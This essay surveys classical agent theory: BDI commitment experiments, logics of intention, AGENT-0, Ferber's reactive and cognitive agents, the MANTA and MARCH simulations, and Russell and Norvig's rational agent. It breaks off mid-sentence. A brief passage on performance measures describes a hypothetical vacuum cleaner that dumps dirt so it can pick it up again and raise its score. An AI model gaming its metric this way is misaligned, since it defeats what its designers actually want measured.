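Suppose the sequencer has scheduled flight QF001 to land at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01, and a new reading then shows a stronger headwind. The agent for QF003 revises its beliefs and calculates that the aircraft will be late on its present course. This event triggers plans for arriving sooner, such as flying faster or taking a shorter path. The agent considers only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, because its library contains no others. It adopts one as an intention, and the system passes the instruction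 to the human flow controllers.

The sequencer is "single-minded", meaning that it keeps its schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in the planned order, or no longer believes that the next aircraft can land on time. Under classical decision theory, it should instead recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changes, even if every aircraft could still arrive as planned.

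Rao and Georgeff describe two other degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. An open-minded agent drops an intention if its beliefs or desires change. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the designer because they do not think any one of these is always right.

They give no figures for how well OASIS scheduled aircraft. Their most specific evidence comes from an air-combat simulator that originally modelled pilots' reasoning with FORTRAN rules. After its developers replaced these rules with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day, though some of this improvement may have come from using a higher-level language.

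### Bold and cautious agents

The best level of commitment is partly an experimental question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for testing it. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and takes tiles to holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment could be useful.

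Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The original gave the agent little to think about, since its only goal was to fill holes and it got the same score however it filled them. In the new version, the agent also has to refuel and stockpile tiles, and it scores more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It can carry several tiles at once, but this uses more fuel.

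Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan.

The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all eleven rates except the slowest and the fastest. The t statistic, which measures the difference relative to the variation between trials, was 1.1 at the slowest rate, rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20, and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60.

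In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them all, so it gains little by ignoring some. As the world speeds up, the agent has less time to think and commitment becomes more valuable. But a committed agent also misses opportunities, and this matters more when it can complete only a small share of the available tasks. In the fastest world, both agents scored very badly. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment did not improve the results.

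Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and Pollack claims only that commitment works there and deserves testing in more complex systems. The best level of commitment presumably depends on how long an agent takes to think compared with how long it takes to act. A thermostat is an extreme case because it chooses again at every moment but takes almost no time to choose. It would therefore gain nothing from commitment, and it has no use for intentions even if we grant it McCarthy's three beliefs and a goal.

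### Defining intention in logic

Other researchers wanted to define what it means for an agent to believe or intend something. Most of them used "possible worlds", which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962. Wooldridge and Jennings explain the approach with a game of poker. A player who holds the ace of spades writes every possible deal of the cards on a separate piece of paper. She then throws away the deals that conflict with what she knows, such as those in which someone else has her ace. Each remaining deal is a possible world, and she believes whatever is true in all of them.

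Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, start with beliefs and goals and define intention by when an agent may drop a goal. The main step is to define a "persistent goal". If x is the agent and p is what it wants to be true, then

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, later p) ∧ BEL(x, not p) ∧ [BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, never p)] before [not GOAL(x, later p)]

The first two parts mean that the agent wants p to become true and believes it isn't true yet. The last part means that the agent can't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. The OASIS sequencer treats its schedule in a similar way.

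An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing it is about to do the action and then doing it. Because of the belief condition, doing the action by accident does not fulfil the intention.

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic, alongside belief and desire. At each moment the agent has three sets of accessible worlds: those it believes possible, those it desires to bring about and those it intends to bring about. Let I(w, t) be the intention-accessible worlds for an agent in world w at time t. Then

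INTEND(p) is true at (w, t) if and only if p is true at time t in every world in I(w, t)

Belief and desire work in the same way with their own sets of worlds.

Each of these worlds is a tree, with a branch for every course of action open to the agent. In OASIS, if only the wind is uncertain, there is a belief-accessible world for each possible wind speed, and its branches are the routes, speeds and heights that the aircraft could choose. Removing the branches in which the aircraft arrives at the wrong time gives the desire-accessible worlds. Keeping only the best of the remaining branches, judged by fuel consumption and similar criteria, gives the intention-accessible worlds.

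Rao and Georgeff also show how to derive these worlds from an ordinary decision tree. For each chance event, they make a separate copy of the tree for each possible outcome. A tree with two possible winds and three possible flying speeds becomes two worlds with three branches each. They assign probabilities to the worlds and payoffs to the branches. The logic also works without these numbers, which is useful when nobody has good estimates of them.

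### Side effects and perfect reasoners

Possible worlds cause trouble when an agent's goal has an unwelcome consequence. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of someone who has a goal of going to the dentist, which will hurt. This person doesn't have a goal of being in pain, but some of the logics imply it. Suppose that every goal-accessible world is also a belief-accessible world. Whatever the patient believes is then true in all the goal-accessible worlds as well, which gives the following argument:

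1. The patient believes that if there is a visit, there will be pain.
2. So "if there is a visit, there will be pain" is true in every goal-accessible world.
3. The patient has the goal of a visit, so there is a visit in every goal-accessible world.
4. So there is pain in every goal-accessible world, and the patient has the goal of being in pain.

Cohen and Levesque's definition provides one way to avoid this problem. If the patient learns of a painless treatment, the patient can drop the goal of being in pain without having suffered any pain and without believing that pain is impossible. So pain was never a persistent goal, and the patient never intended it. This depends on the patient being able to give up the belief that a visit involves pain.

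Another solution is to reject the assumption about the worlds. Rao and Georgeff describe a system in which the belief-accessible and desire-accessible worlds only have to overlap. The patient can then have a desire-accessible world in which the visit is painless, even though the patient doesn't believe such a visit is possible. This blocks step 2. But each attitude still includes everything that follows from it by logic alone, so if a visit logically implied pain, the patient would still desire the pain.

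For belief, this creates the problem of logical omniscience. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so the agent believes all of the infinitely many logical truths. If two beliefs together imply a third statement, the agent believes that too. An agent that believes the basic axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Dennett had accepted something similar for the intentional stance. If we don't assume that a creature believes what follows from its beliefs, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid, so we can't predict what it will do.

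In earlier work, Hector Levesque distinguished a small set of explicit beliefs from a much larger set of implicit ones, which includes the consequences of the explicit ones. Critics replied that this account still makes unrealistic predictions in some cases. Kurt Konolige gave up possible worlds and represented an agent by a set of stored statements, Δ, and a set of inference rules, ρ. The agent believes exactly the statements that it can derive from Δ using ρ, so an agent whose rules are too weak to derive Fermat's last theorem from Δ doesn't believe the theorem.

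Shoham answers that assuming perfect reasoning can be a harmless simplification. Researchers who study computer networks use logics with this assumption to prove things about what one processor "knows" about another. The assumption works there because the processors' knowledge is so simple that the time they need to reason about it hardly matters. It would not work for codes that rely on a calculation being difficult, since a perfect reasoner would already know the answer.

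PRS avoids the problem by not using the logic while it runs. Rao and Georgeff note that a theorem prover might take unlimited time, so they would use one only beforehand, to check how an agent will behave. A running agent stores simple facts with no if-then statements, so it has much less to derive, but the logic therefore describes the ideal agent better than it describes the program. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings also considered the link between intention and action unsolved. An intention makes an agent more likely to act but doesn't guarantee that it will, and nobody had found a satisfactory way to express this in logic.

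### Programming with beliefs and commitments

In PRS, a programmer writes plans and the interpreter manages the agent's intentions. Shoham wanted mental states to be part of the programming language, and in 1989 coined the term "agent-oriented programming" for this. Shoham's 1993 paper defines an agent as any entity whose state people view as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Shoham concludes that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", meaning that hardware or software becomes an agent when somebody chooses to analyse and control it in these terms.

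This could make the labels arbitrary. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already warned against giving parts of programs impressive names, and Shoham agreed that if "belief" and "commitment" were only labels, a programmer could swap them or call them "F112" and "F358". Shoham therefore set three requirements for using a mental term. The term must have a precise theory that roughly matches its everyday meaning, the part of the machine it refers to must obey that theory, and the theory must be useful for analysing or designing the machine, which it would not be for a light switch.

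Shoham's first language, AGENT-0, has beliefs, capabilities and commitments. A program lists what the agent can do, what it believes at the start and the rules under which it takes on commitments. Here is one such rule:

(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action) (B (now (myfriend ?a))) (?a ?action))

It means that if anyone asks the agent to do something, and the agent believes that this person is currently its friend, the agent commits to doing it. At regular intervals the interpreter updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, then carries out any commitments that have come due. Before adding a commitment, it checks that the agent can do the action and hasn't already committed to not doing it.

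Shoham's example is an airline's booking agent, which confirms a reservation by committing to issue a boarding pass an hour before the flight, provided the passenger is there. A passenger called Smith asks on 1 March about flights from San Francisco to New York on 18 April. Smith requests a boarding pass for the 8:30 flight, asks whether the agent is committed to issuing it, and learns that it isn't. Smith then requests one for the 10:00 flight. The agent believes that seats remain and isn't committed to putting Smith on another flight at the same time, so it commits to issuing the pass and reduces its count of free seats by one. At 9:00 on 18 April, Smith arrives at the airport and the agent issues the pass.

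AGENT-0 is much simpler than PRS in some ways. Its agents can commit only to actions they can perform directly, so they can't take on a goal that requires planning. They are, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible", because they accept everything anyone tells them and drop any earlier belief that contradicts it. These limits keep the interpreter simple. Each belief is a single fact or its negation, so the interpreter can check for contradictions quickly. Shoham regarded the language as a first experiment and was surprised by how many applications it had.

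Shoham also hoped that programmers could control ordinary devices in this way, including cars, cameras and digital watches. A separate program would translate a description of each device into mental terms, so manufacturers would not have to design it with beliefs. Shoham thought it would be "ridiculous" to ask every designer of a robot arm to do that. The translation is difficult because a camera's beliefs might correspond to the state of one component or to a complicated sequence of changes in several. Shoham suggested that people should specify some of these correspondences themselves, such as what the camera believes when its light meter gives a certain reading, but had no results to report.

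## Ferber's division between cognitive and reactive agents

Multi-agent systems contain several agents that share an environment and interact. Researchers on these systems wanted one definition of an agent that covered both Herbert, the robot that fetched soda cans, and OASIS, the air-traffic system, although the two work very differently. Ferber (1995) offered such a definition in *Les Systèmes Multi Agents* and then divided agents into two kinds. A cognitive agent reasons with an explicit, symbolic representation of the world, while a reactive agent has no such representation. Some of the best evidence for what reactive agents can do came from Jacques Ferber's laboratory at the Université Paris 6.

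### A definition in nine clauses

Ferber thought that people used the word "agent" rather vaguely, and he proposed what he called a minimal common definition. An agent is a physical or virtual entity that:

- can act in an environment;
- can communicate directly with other agents;
- has tendencies that drive it, such as individual objectives or a satisfaction or survival function that it tries to optimise;
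- has resources of its own;
- can perceive its environment, but only to a limited extent;
- has only a partial representation of that environment, and possibly none;
- has skills and offers services;
- may be able to reproduce;
- behaves in a way that tends to satisfy its objectives, given its resources and skills, and depending on what it perceives, what it represents and what messages it receives.

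The clause on tendencies is meant to capture autonomy. A user's commands do not direct an agent, and it can accept or refuse requests from other agents. For Ferber, this distinguishes agents from objects and software modules. Autonomy also covers resources such as energy, memory and processor time, which the agent manages for itself. The clause on representation is there because no agent has a view of everything, just as nobody who helps to build an Airbus knows every detail of it. The words "possibly none" admit robots like Herbert, which Bent's definition would exclude.

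Ferber drops some of the nine clauses in his minimal definition for special cases. The definition of a "purely communicating" agent, such as a program on a network, has no perception clause, and the agent represents other agents instead of a physical space. A "purely situated" agent does not communicate directly and has practically no representation of its environment. Both kinds still have resources, skills, something that drives them, and behaviour that serves their objectives.

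Ferber describes the whole system using an environment E, a set of objects O with positions in E, and a set of agents A ⊆ O, which are the active objects. He also includes relations between objects, operations that agents can perform on objects, and laws for how the world responds. If A = O and E is empty, the system consists only of agents that exchange messages.

The modeller partly decides what goes into A. In *Des systèmes multi-agents pour simuler le vivant*, a paper on simulating living things, Ferber notes that a modeller can treat each ant as an agent or treat a whole colony as one. A town or a shoal of fish can also be an agent.

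### Two schools

According to Ferber, the cognitive school grew out of attempts to get expert systems (programs that hold specialist knowledge) to communicate and cooperate. Its systems contain a few agents, each with its own knowledge base, goals and plans. The agents have to coordinate and sometimes negotiate, so researchers borrowed ideas from the sociology of organisations and small groups.

Researchers in the reactive school borrowed from biology and held that a system can behave intelligently even if none of its agents is intelligent. Their favourite example was the ants' nest, where no ant has strict authority over the others but the colony still finds food, builds and looks after its young. A reactive agent is very weak by itself, and Ferber thinks it is interesting mainly as a member of a population. If there are enough agents, losing one makes little difference.

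Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, makes a similar division but calls cognitive agents "deliberative". He also treats "interacting" agents, which coordinate through communication and negotiation, as a separate line of research.

Ferber reports an experiment by Thierry Bouron that suggests what agents can gain from negotiation. Simulated predators had to surround prey that moved at random. The simplest predators headed for the nearest prey they could see, and predators of a slightly better type told each other where prey was. The three most elaborate types recruited teams by contract. With two predators for every prey, the two simpler types completed 53% and 80% of the captures, while the three contracting types completed between 89% and 96%. The contracting predators sent more messages but moved less. Some of them could also delegate tasks or merge teams,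 which helped when predators were scarce but not when there were two for every prey.

Ferber suggests that the essential difference between cognitive and reactive agents may be the ability to anticipate. Suppose a robot has to get through a locked door. A cognitive robot can plan to go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and open it. A reactive robot could follow four rules that its designer wrote:

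1. If you are at the door and have a key, open the door.
2. If you are at the door without a key, try to open it.
3. If the door does not open and you have no key, go and look for one.
4. If you are looking for a key and there is one in front of you, take it and go to the door.

The cognitive robot takes fewer steps because it fetches the key before walking to the door. The reactive robot does better if the door is unlocked, because it opens the door without fetching the key first. Ferber credits the intelligence of this behaviour mostly to the designer.

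The robot in this example is not purely reactive in Wooldridge's formal sense, because it needs some internal state. Rule 4 applies only when the robot is looking for a key, which cannot be determined from what is in front of it.

### Four types of agent

Ferber found the division into two kinds too simple, so he added a second axis for what drives an agent's conduct. Some agents pursue goals or satisfy needs of their own, while others respond by reflex to stimuli or requests. Combining the two axes gives four types:

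| | Cognitive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by internal goals or needs | Intentional agent: a robot that plans how to fetch a key | Drive-based agent: one that acts to keep up its energy level |
| Driven by stimuli or requests | "Module" agent: a database that answers queries | Tropic agent: a robot that follows a trail of marks to some ore |

Ferber gives the database and the energy level as examples when he introduces the types. The other two examples also come from his book, but he uses them to make different points.

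Ferber places module agents at the limit of what counts as an agent, because they answer requests directly without adopting them as goals. They arguably fall outside his own definition, since he distinguishes agents from software modules by an agent's freedom to refuse requests.

Drive-based and tropic agents are also hard to tell apart. A predator that has just eaten may ignore a signal that would attract a hungry one, so its behaviour depends on both the signal and its internal state. Ferber calls the boundary relatively arbitrary and mostly just uses the term "reactive" from then on.

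### Eco-problem-solving

The reactive school needed to show that a group of simple agents could do something difficult. One attempt was eco-problem-solving, which treats the pieces of a puzzle as agents. Each piece has a goal, such as being on top of a particular piece, and is "satisfied" when it reaches that goal. If another piece is in the way, the first piece "attacks" it. The attacked piece has to flee, and may need to attack other pieces to make room. An attacker can forbid certain escape routes.

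Suppose block C is on B, B is on A, and A is on the table. The goal is to swap the upper two, so that B is on C and C is on A. The agents proceed as follows:

1. C needs to be on A, but B is in the way, so C attacks B.
2. B cannot move while C is on top of it, so B attacks C.
3. C flees to the table, and then B does too.
4. C moves onto A, and B moves onto C.

Here each block deals only with whatever is in its way, and a record of the moves gives a plan. A conventional planner would instead search through possible arrangements of all the blocks.

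Alexis Drogoul and a colleague applied the method to the N-puzzle, in which a player slides square tiles around a frame with one empty space until they are in order. Each tile's goal is to reach its own square. The hardest part is filling the corners. In one of Ferber's examples, seven other tiles have to move before a tile can advance toward its square.

The program solved puzzles from 3 × 3, with eight tiles, to 30 × 30, with 899. Ferber reports averages over 100 runs at each size:

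| Tiles | Time (seconds) | Moves | Moves per tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 48.9 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 142.1 | 9.5 |
| 99 | 35.5 | 1,947.7 | 19.7 |
| 899 | 1,179.6 | 23,009 | 25.6 |

Ferber says that nobody had solved some of these puzzles before because they were so large that they required too much computation. He also cites a proof that the method works for puzzles of any size.

However, the solutions are long. The program took almost 49 moves on average to solve the eight-tile puzzle, though no solvable arrangement needs more than 31. Ferber also says that the complexity grows linearly with the size of the puzzle, but the running times grow faster than that. Between the smallest and largest puzzles, the number of tiles rises about 112-fold and the time about 5,300-fold, which is still far slower growth than one would expect from an exhaustive search.

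The method handles interference well. In one test, a simulated baby moved blocks around while the program was stacking them. The program treated each new arrangement as a starting position and usually finished quickly, although frequent interruptions led to extra moves.

It is less clear how much of the intelligence belongs to the group. The designer gives every tile its final position and writes the procedure for choosing where to flee, which Ferber says is usually the hardest part. When the method solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, it reproduced the standard algorithm. Ferber wondered whether he and his colleagues had programmed the algorithm in disguise. He concluded that the puzzle's constraints leave hardly any other way to solve it without backtracking. With a fourth peg, the behaviour began to vary.

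The tiles are also odd agents by Ferber's own standard. He says an agent can refuse a request, but a tile must flee when it is attacked.

### The MANTA ant colony

Drogoul's MANTA project simulates colonies of the ant *Ectatomma ruidum* to test whether a colony can organise its work without central control. The agents start with no description of the final arrangement. The eggs, larvae and food are agents as well as the ants. They give off signals that weaken with distance, so a hungry larva attracts mostly nearby workers.

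Each task an ant can do has a weight w, which represents how strongly the ant tends towards it, and a matching signal, whose strength at the ant's position is x. The activity level of task i is

aᵢ = (wᵢ / sum of all the ant's weights) × xᵢ

The ant switches to a task if the task's level is above a fixed threshold and higher than the levels of the ant's current task and all other available tasks. Each time the ant selects a task, that task's weight increases slightly.

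Suppose two ants stand at the same spot, where the egg signal is 4 and the larva signal is 6. The first ant has three tasks with a weight of 1 each. Its levels are 4/3 for eggs and 2 for larvae, so it tends the larvae. The second ant has tended eggs so often that its weight for that task has risen to 2. Its levels are 2 for eggs and 1.5 for larvae, so it tends the eggs. Ants that start out identical can therefore become specialists. At the same time, feeding a larva weakens its signal, which stops too many ants from doing the same job.

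In one experiment, Drogoul and his colleagues scattered 50 eggs, 50 larvae and 50 pieces of food among 30 identical ants, which had to sort them into three piles. The ants divided their working time roughly in proportion to the amount of each thing. They also fell into five groups: eight egg nurses, seven food handlers, four larva nurses, three that tended larvae but were often idle, and eight without a speciality. This division of labour was simpler than in a real nest, but very stable across experiments.

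In a harder test, a single queen started in an empty nest and had to find food and raise the first workers before she starved. About 78% of the simulated colonies failed, which Ferber compares with about 86% of real ones. But a simulated colony failed if it didn't reach 20 workers, while a real colony was counted as a failure only if it never reached ten. With a threshold of ten, the simulated failure rate would have been the same or lower, so the gap between the two rates is at least as large as these figures suggest. The simulated populations of eggs and larvae did follow a similar pattern to those in real nests, though with smoother curves.

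*When Ants Play Chess*, Ferderer and Bowering's (2023) slide summary of a paper by Drogoul, describes one strategy that emerged in the successful colonies. These colonies avoided having to care for eggs and larvae at the same time, as real colonies do. No ant had a rule telling it to do this.

MANTA shows that local rules can be enough to organise a colony, but not that real ants use these rules. Simulation is also easier than working with real robots. Ferber describes similar work by Lynne Parker in which real robots' faulty and incomplete sensor readings made their collective behaviour worse. He still took her results as confirming that reactive agents can divide up work without a coordinator.

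### Chess without a player

Chess is a harder case for the reactive school because good players plan ahead and consider the whole board. Drogoul's program MARCH, short for Multi-Agent Reactive Chess, makes each piece an agent that knows only about its own surroundings. Jenne and Pick outline how it chooses a move in *Discussion of Emergent Strategy When Ants Play Chess*, another slide summary of Drogoul's paper. Each piece identifies the enemy pieces it threatens, and those pieces spread their value over the squares between themselves and the attacker. Each piece then gives a mark to every square it could move to, and the program picks at random among the moves with the highest marks.

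Ferderer and Bowering explain the marks with an example, using the usual piece values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A square gets 10 points for each friendly piece that covers it and loses 10 for each enemy piece that does. The program adds the value of any pieces that the moving piece would newly threaten or defend. It then subtracts the moving piece's own value, and subtracts another 10 because that piece will no longer be covering the square from elsewhere.

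In their example, four friendly pieces and no enemy pieces cover e2, which gives 40. Moving a piece worth 3 there would defend pieces worth 3 and 9, which adds 12. Subtracting 13 leaves a mark of 39. Moving a piece of the same value to a6, which one piece from each side covers, would threaten only a pawn and has a mark of −12.

In 200 games against average human players, MARCH won 57, lost 83 and drew 60. Most of its losses came early in the game, when there were few threats for the pieces to react to. It played better once the pieces were deployed, and sometimes seemed to follow a plan, but the coordination never lasted. Against the much stronger program GNU Chess, it lost 47 of 50 games and drew the other three.

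Drogoul concluded that a reasonably strong chess program needs a global strategy as well as local tactics. MARCH already has one global step, in which it compares the marks across the whole board to decide which piece moves. But this comparison covers only one move and cannot prepare for later ones.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kofman, Campitelli and Levin also gave each piece its own local rules, with no memory or planning. The pieces could see only a few squares around them, though they could tell each other where the enemy king was. Pieces with hand-written rules won about 20% of their games against a deliberately weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish. Tuning the rules with simulated evolution raised this to 44%. The best teams reached a chess rating of about 1050, roughly that of a novice.

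With the original rules, the win rate stopped improving once pieces could see two squares away. When Kofman and colleagues gave the pieces a drive to threaten enemy pieces, the win rate for those that could see seven squares rose from 20% to 42%. So a wider view was useful only when the pieces had rules that used it. The pieces were still bad at finishing games, and often crowded around the enemy king until it had no legal move, which turned a winning position into a draw.

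Reactive agents suit the N-puzzle and the ant colony because no opponent exploits their lack of foresight. When a tile takes a detour, the solution only gets longer, whereas a chess piece's detour may lose the game.

### Putting both kinds in one agent

If reactive agents lack foresight and cognitive agents are slow, an obvious response is to combine fast reactions and planning in one agent. Müller describes "layered" or "hybrid" architectures that do this, in which one layer monitors for danger while another plans. ATLANTIS, a robot architecture by Erann Gat, has a controller for basic activities and a deliberator for slow work such as planning. A sequencer between them starts and stops the basic activities and the planning. A later system, 3T, also has three layers but puts urgent reactions entirely in the lowest one, which makes the middle layer simpler.

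Wooldridge distinguishes two ways of arranging the layers. In horizontal layering, every layer receives input from the sensors and can propose actions, so each layer works rather like an agent. In vertical layering, at most one layer deals with the sensors and at most one with the actions, and the layers pass information and control to one another.

Innes Ferguson's TouringMachines has a horizontal architecture with a reactive layer, a planning layer and a modelling layer, which represents other agents and predicts conflicts with them. In the original simulated vehicle, a reactive rule might turn the vehicle away from a kerb while the planning layer works out a route. The layers can produce incompatible actions, so a set of control rules selects between them. For instance, these rules can keep information about an obstacle from reaching the reactive layer if another layer is better able to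 handle it.

Müller's InteRRaP is a vertical architecture with three layers. The lowest handles routine behaviour, the middle one plans for the agent alone, and the top one plans cooperation with other agents. If a layer cannot deal with a situation, it passes the problem up, and higher layers act by using the ones below. For example, if two robots meet in an aisle too narrow for both, and neither can get past by simple avoidance or by replanning its own route, the problem reaches the top layer, where the robots can negotiate over which one backs up.

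The choice affects how many interactions a designer may have to consider. If there are n layers and each can propose m actions, a horizontal design has up to mⁿ combinations of proposals. A vertical design has n − 1 boundaries between layers, with at most m² combinations at each, for a total of at most m²(n − 1). With five layers and four actions each, the maximum is 1,024 combinations for the horizontal design and 64 for the vertical one. But vertical layering is more fragile, because a decision may have to pass through every layer, and a fault in any layer can disrupt it.

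### A scale instead of two kinds

A TouringMachines agent is reactive when it avoids a kerb and cognitive when it plans a route, so the two labels describe its layers better than the whole agent. Müller's criticisms of simpler designs also suggest that complex tasks require a mixture of the two. As of 1998, he knew of no robot built only on Brooks's subsumption architecture that could do complex tasks requiring cooperation or reasoning about how to achieve goals.

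Ferber had already warned against taking the division literally. He describes a scale that runs from agents with no representations to agents with only symbolic ones. Agents that adapt by storing numbers, as the MANTA ants do with their weights, are near the reactive end. Agents further along find their way with a "mental map" that is not a set of symbolic statements. The robot Toto, with its map of office landmarks, was one of these. Ferber called the division a working classification and said researchers should go beyond it whenever necessary.

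An agent's place on the scale also depends on where we draw its boundary. Ferber compares multi-agent systems to Russian dolls, because an agent can consist of smaller agents. Each piece in MARCH is reactive, but a human opponent plays against the whole team and may reasonably treat it as a single player. One of the aims Ferber set for the field was to build cognitive agents out of reactive parts. Such a system would be cognitive as a whole even though every component was reactive.

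## Russell and Norvig's rational agent

Ferber sorted agents by what they contain and what drives them, while Russell and Norvig, in a textbook published the same year, 1995, asked how well an agent does. They define an agent very broadly, as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Outside observers set a measure of the agent's performance. A rational agent is one that, for every possible sequence of percepts, picks the action expected to maximise that measure, given the sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge.

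More students have probably encountered this definition than any other. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, report that 200 colleges and universities used Russell and Norvig's textbook in 1995. Pearson, its publisher, puts the figure for the fourth edition at more than 1,500 universities.

### Rational, omniscient and successful

What is rational for an agent depends on the performance measure, what the agent has perceived, what it knows about the environment and which actions it can perform. It doesn't depend on the actual outcome. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him. Someone with a radar for detecting falling doors would have been more successful, but not more rational. The man's decision to cross was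 still rational because he had no way to foresee the accident.

Russell and Norvig set the standard this way for a practical reason. If an agent had to do whatever turned out best, nobody could design one without knowing the future.

A rational agent sometimes acts just to get information. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses a busy road without looking. He is irrational under their definition even though his percepts don't include the approaching truck, because crossing with so little information is too risky and looking first would have raised his expected performance.

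But an agent can only gather information that its sensors can detect. Most clocks have no sensors for location, so a clock carried from California to Australia keeps showing California time. Russell and Norvig still consider the clock rational because it can't perceive the move.

### What to measure

Russell and Norvig want the performance measure to score states of the environment. If the measure were based on the agent's own opinion, the agent could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that it had done well.

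Russell and Norvig generally advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. In the third edition, they give the example of a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A rational cleaner could pick up the dirt, dump it on the floor and pick it up again to raise its score. A better measure gives points for a clean floor, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise.

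Timing also matters. A score for the first hour alone would favour cleaners that start fast and then do nothing. A score for average cleanliness doesn't distinguish a cleaner that does a mediocre job all day from one that works energetically but takes long breaks. Somebody has to decide which is preferable before anyone can say which is rational.

### The vacuum-cleaner world

Their main example is a world with two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A simple cleaner follows three rules:

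1. If the square is dirty, suck.
2. If the square is clean and it is A, move right.
3. If the square is clean and it is B, move left.

Suppose the performance measure gives one point for each clean square at each time step, for 1,000 steps. The layout is known in advance, but the position of the dirt and the starting square are not. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always works and the sensors are accurate. Russell and Norvig state that the simple cleaner is rational under these conditions and leave the proof as an exercise.

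We can prove this by counting the clean squares after each action, beginning with a cleaner that starts in A. If B is clean, both squares are clean after every action, for a total of 2,000 points. If only B is dirty, the cleaner must first move there, so only one square is clean after the first action and the total is 1,999. If both are dirty, it needs three actions to clean them, and only one square is clean after each of the first two, so the total is 1,998. No cleaner could do better from any of these starting points, even if it could see both squares at once. The same argument works for a start in B. The simple cleaner therefore has the best expected score, whatever the probability of each pattern of dirt.

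Now suppose that each move costs a point. The simple cleaner keeps going back and forth after both squares are clean, and loses a point each time. A better cleaner would clean its first square, move to the other, clean that if necessary and stop. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has moved yet. These are the scores for a start in A:

| Dirty squares at the start | Simple cleaner, moves free | Simple cleaner, moves cost 1 | Cleaner with memory, moves cost 1 |
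|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| A only | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| B only | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Both | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |

No fixed set of rules without memory does as well as the cleaner with memory. A cleaner that leaves A when A is clean but always stays in B gets the same scores if it starts in A, but if it starts in B it never finds out whether A is dirty. A cleaner that sometimes moves at random would eventually clean both squares, but would keep wasting moves afterwards.

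Even the cleaner with memory is rational only under certain conditions. Its one move is worth making if the chance of dirt in the other square is above about one in a thousand, because the cleaner loses a point at almost every remaining step if dirt is left there. With two steps to go, the move can't raise the total score, since it loses a point and gains at most one. If clean squares can become dirty again, the cleaner should occasionally go back and check.

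### Judging an agent from outside

The simple cleaner has the same three rules in both versions of the task but is rational in only one. It is purely reactive, so an agent can be rational without memory, plans or any representation of its goal. A cognitive agent can be irrational if, for example, it makes an excellent plan too late to use it. Ferber's division therefore describes how an agent works, while "rational" describes how well its behaviour suits a particular task.

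Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian make this explicit in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), where they write that what matters at first about an agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". They take this view partly to accommodate the work of researchers such as Brooks.

Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, doubt that the textbook is consistent about what makes an agent rational. They find two notions in the 1995 chapter. In the first, the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful, which concerns only the action. In the second, an "ideal" rational agent selects actions using its percepts and built-in knowledge, which they think emphasizes the agent's inner workings.

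Russell and Norvig offered the first version only as an approximation, and the vacuum cleaner example suggests that they didn't mean the second the way Barnard and Simon read it. The cleaner's rules make sense because clean squares stay clean. The designer knew this and wrote suitable rules, but the cleaner itself doesn't store the fact. Barnard and Simon's deeper disagreement with the textbook is that they think an agent can genuinely pursue a goal only if it can represent that goal. In their view, the simple cleaner's actions happen to achieve someone else's goal.

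Whether the cleaner is rational also depends on a performance measure that people choose. One of the textbook's exercises is to decide whether there is a task environment in which every agent is rational. There is, because if every outcome earns the same score, no action is better than any other. So we learn very little from being told that an agent is rational until somebody has fixed the performance measure.

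A less demanding notion of rationality judges an agent by its own goals. Wooldridge and Jennings attribute to Julia Galliers the view that a rational agent acts to achieve its goals and doesn't act in ways that prevent their achievement, at least as far as its beliefs permit. If we grant the simple cleaner the goal of a clean floor, its pointless trips don't prevent that, so it remains rational in Galliers's sense even when each move loses a point. The man who crosses without looking may also be rational in this sense, if he believes the road is empty. Russell and Norvig's test is harder to pass because it requires the action with the best expected result, and the options include gathering information.

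### A table with 1,398,100 entries

A designer could also build the simple cleaner as a lookup table, with an action for every possible percept sequence. If P is the set of possible percepts and the agent lives for T steps, the table needs

|P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ

entries. The vacuum cleaner has four percepts, so for a life of only ten steps this comes to

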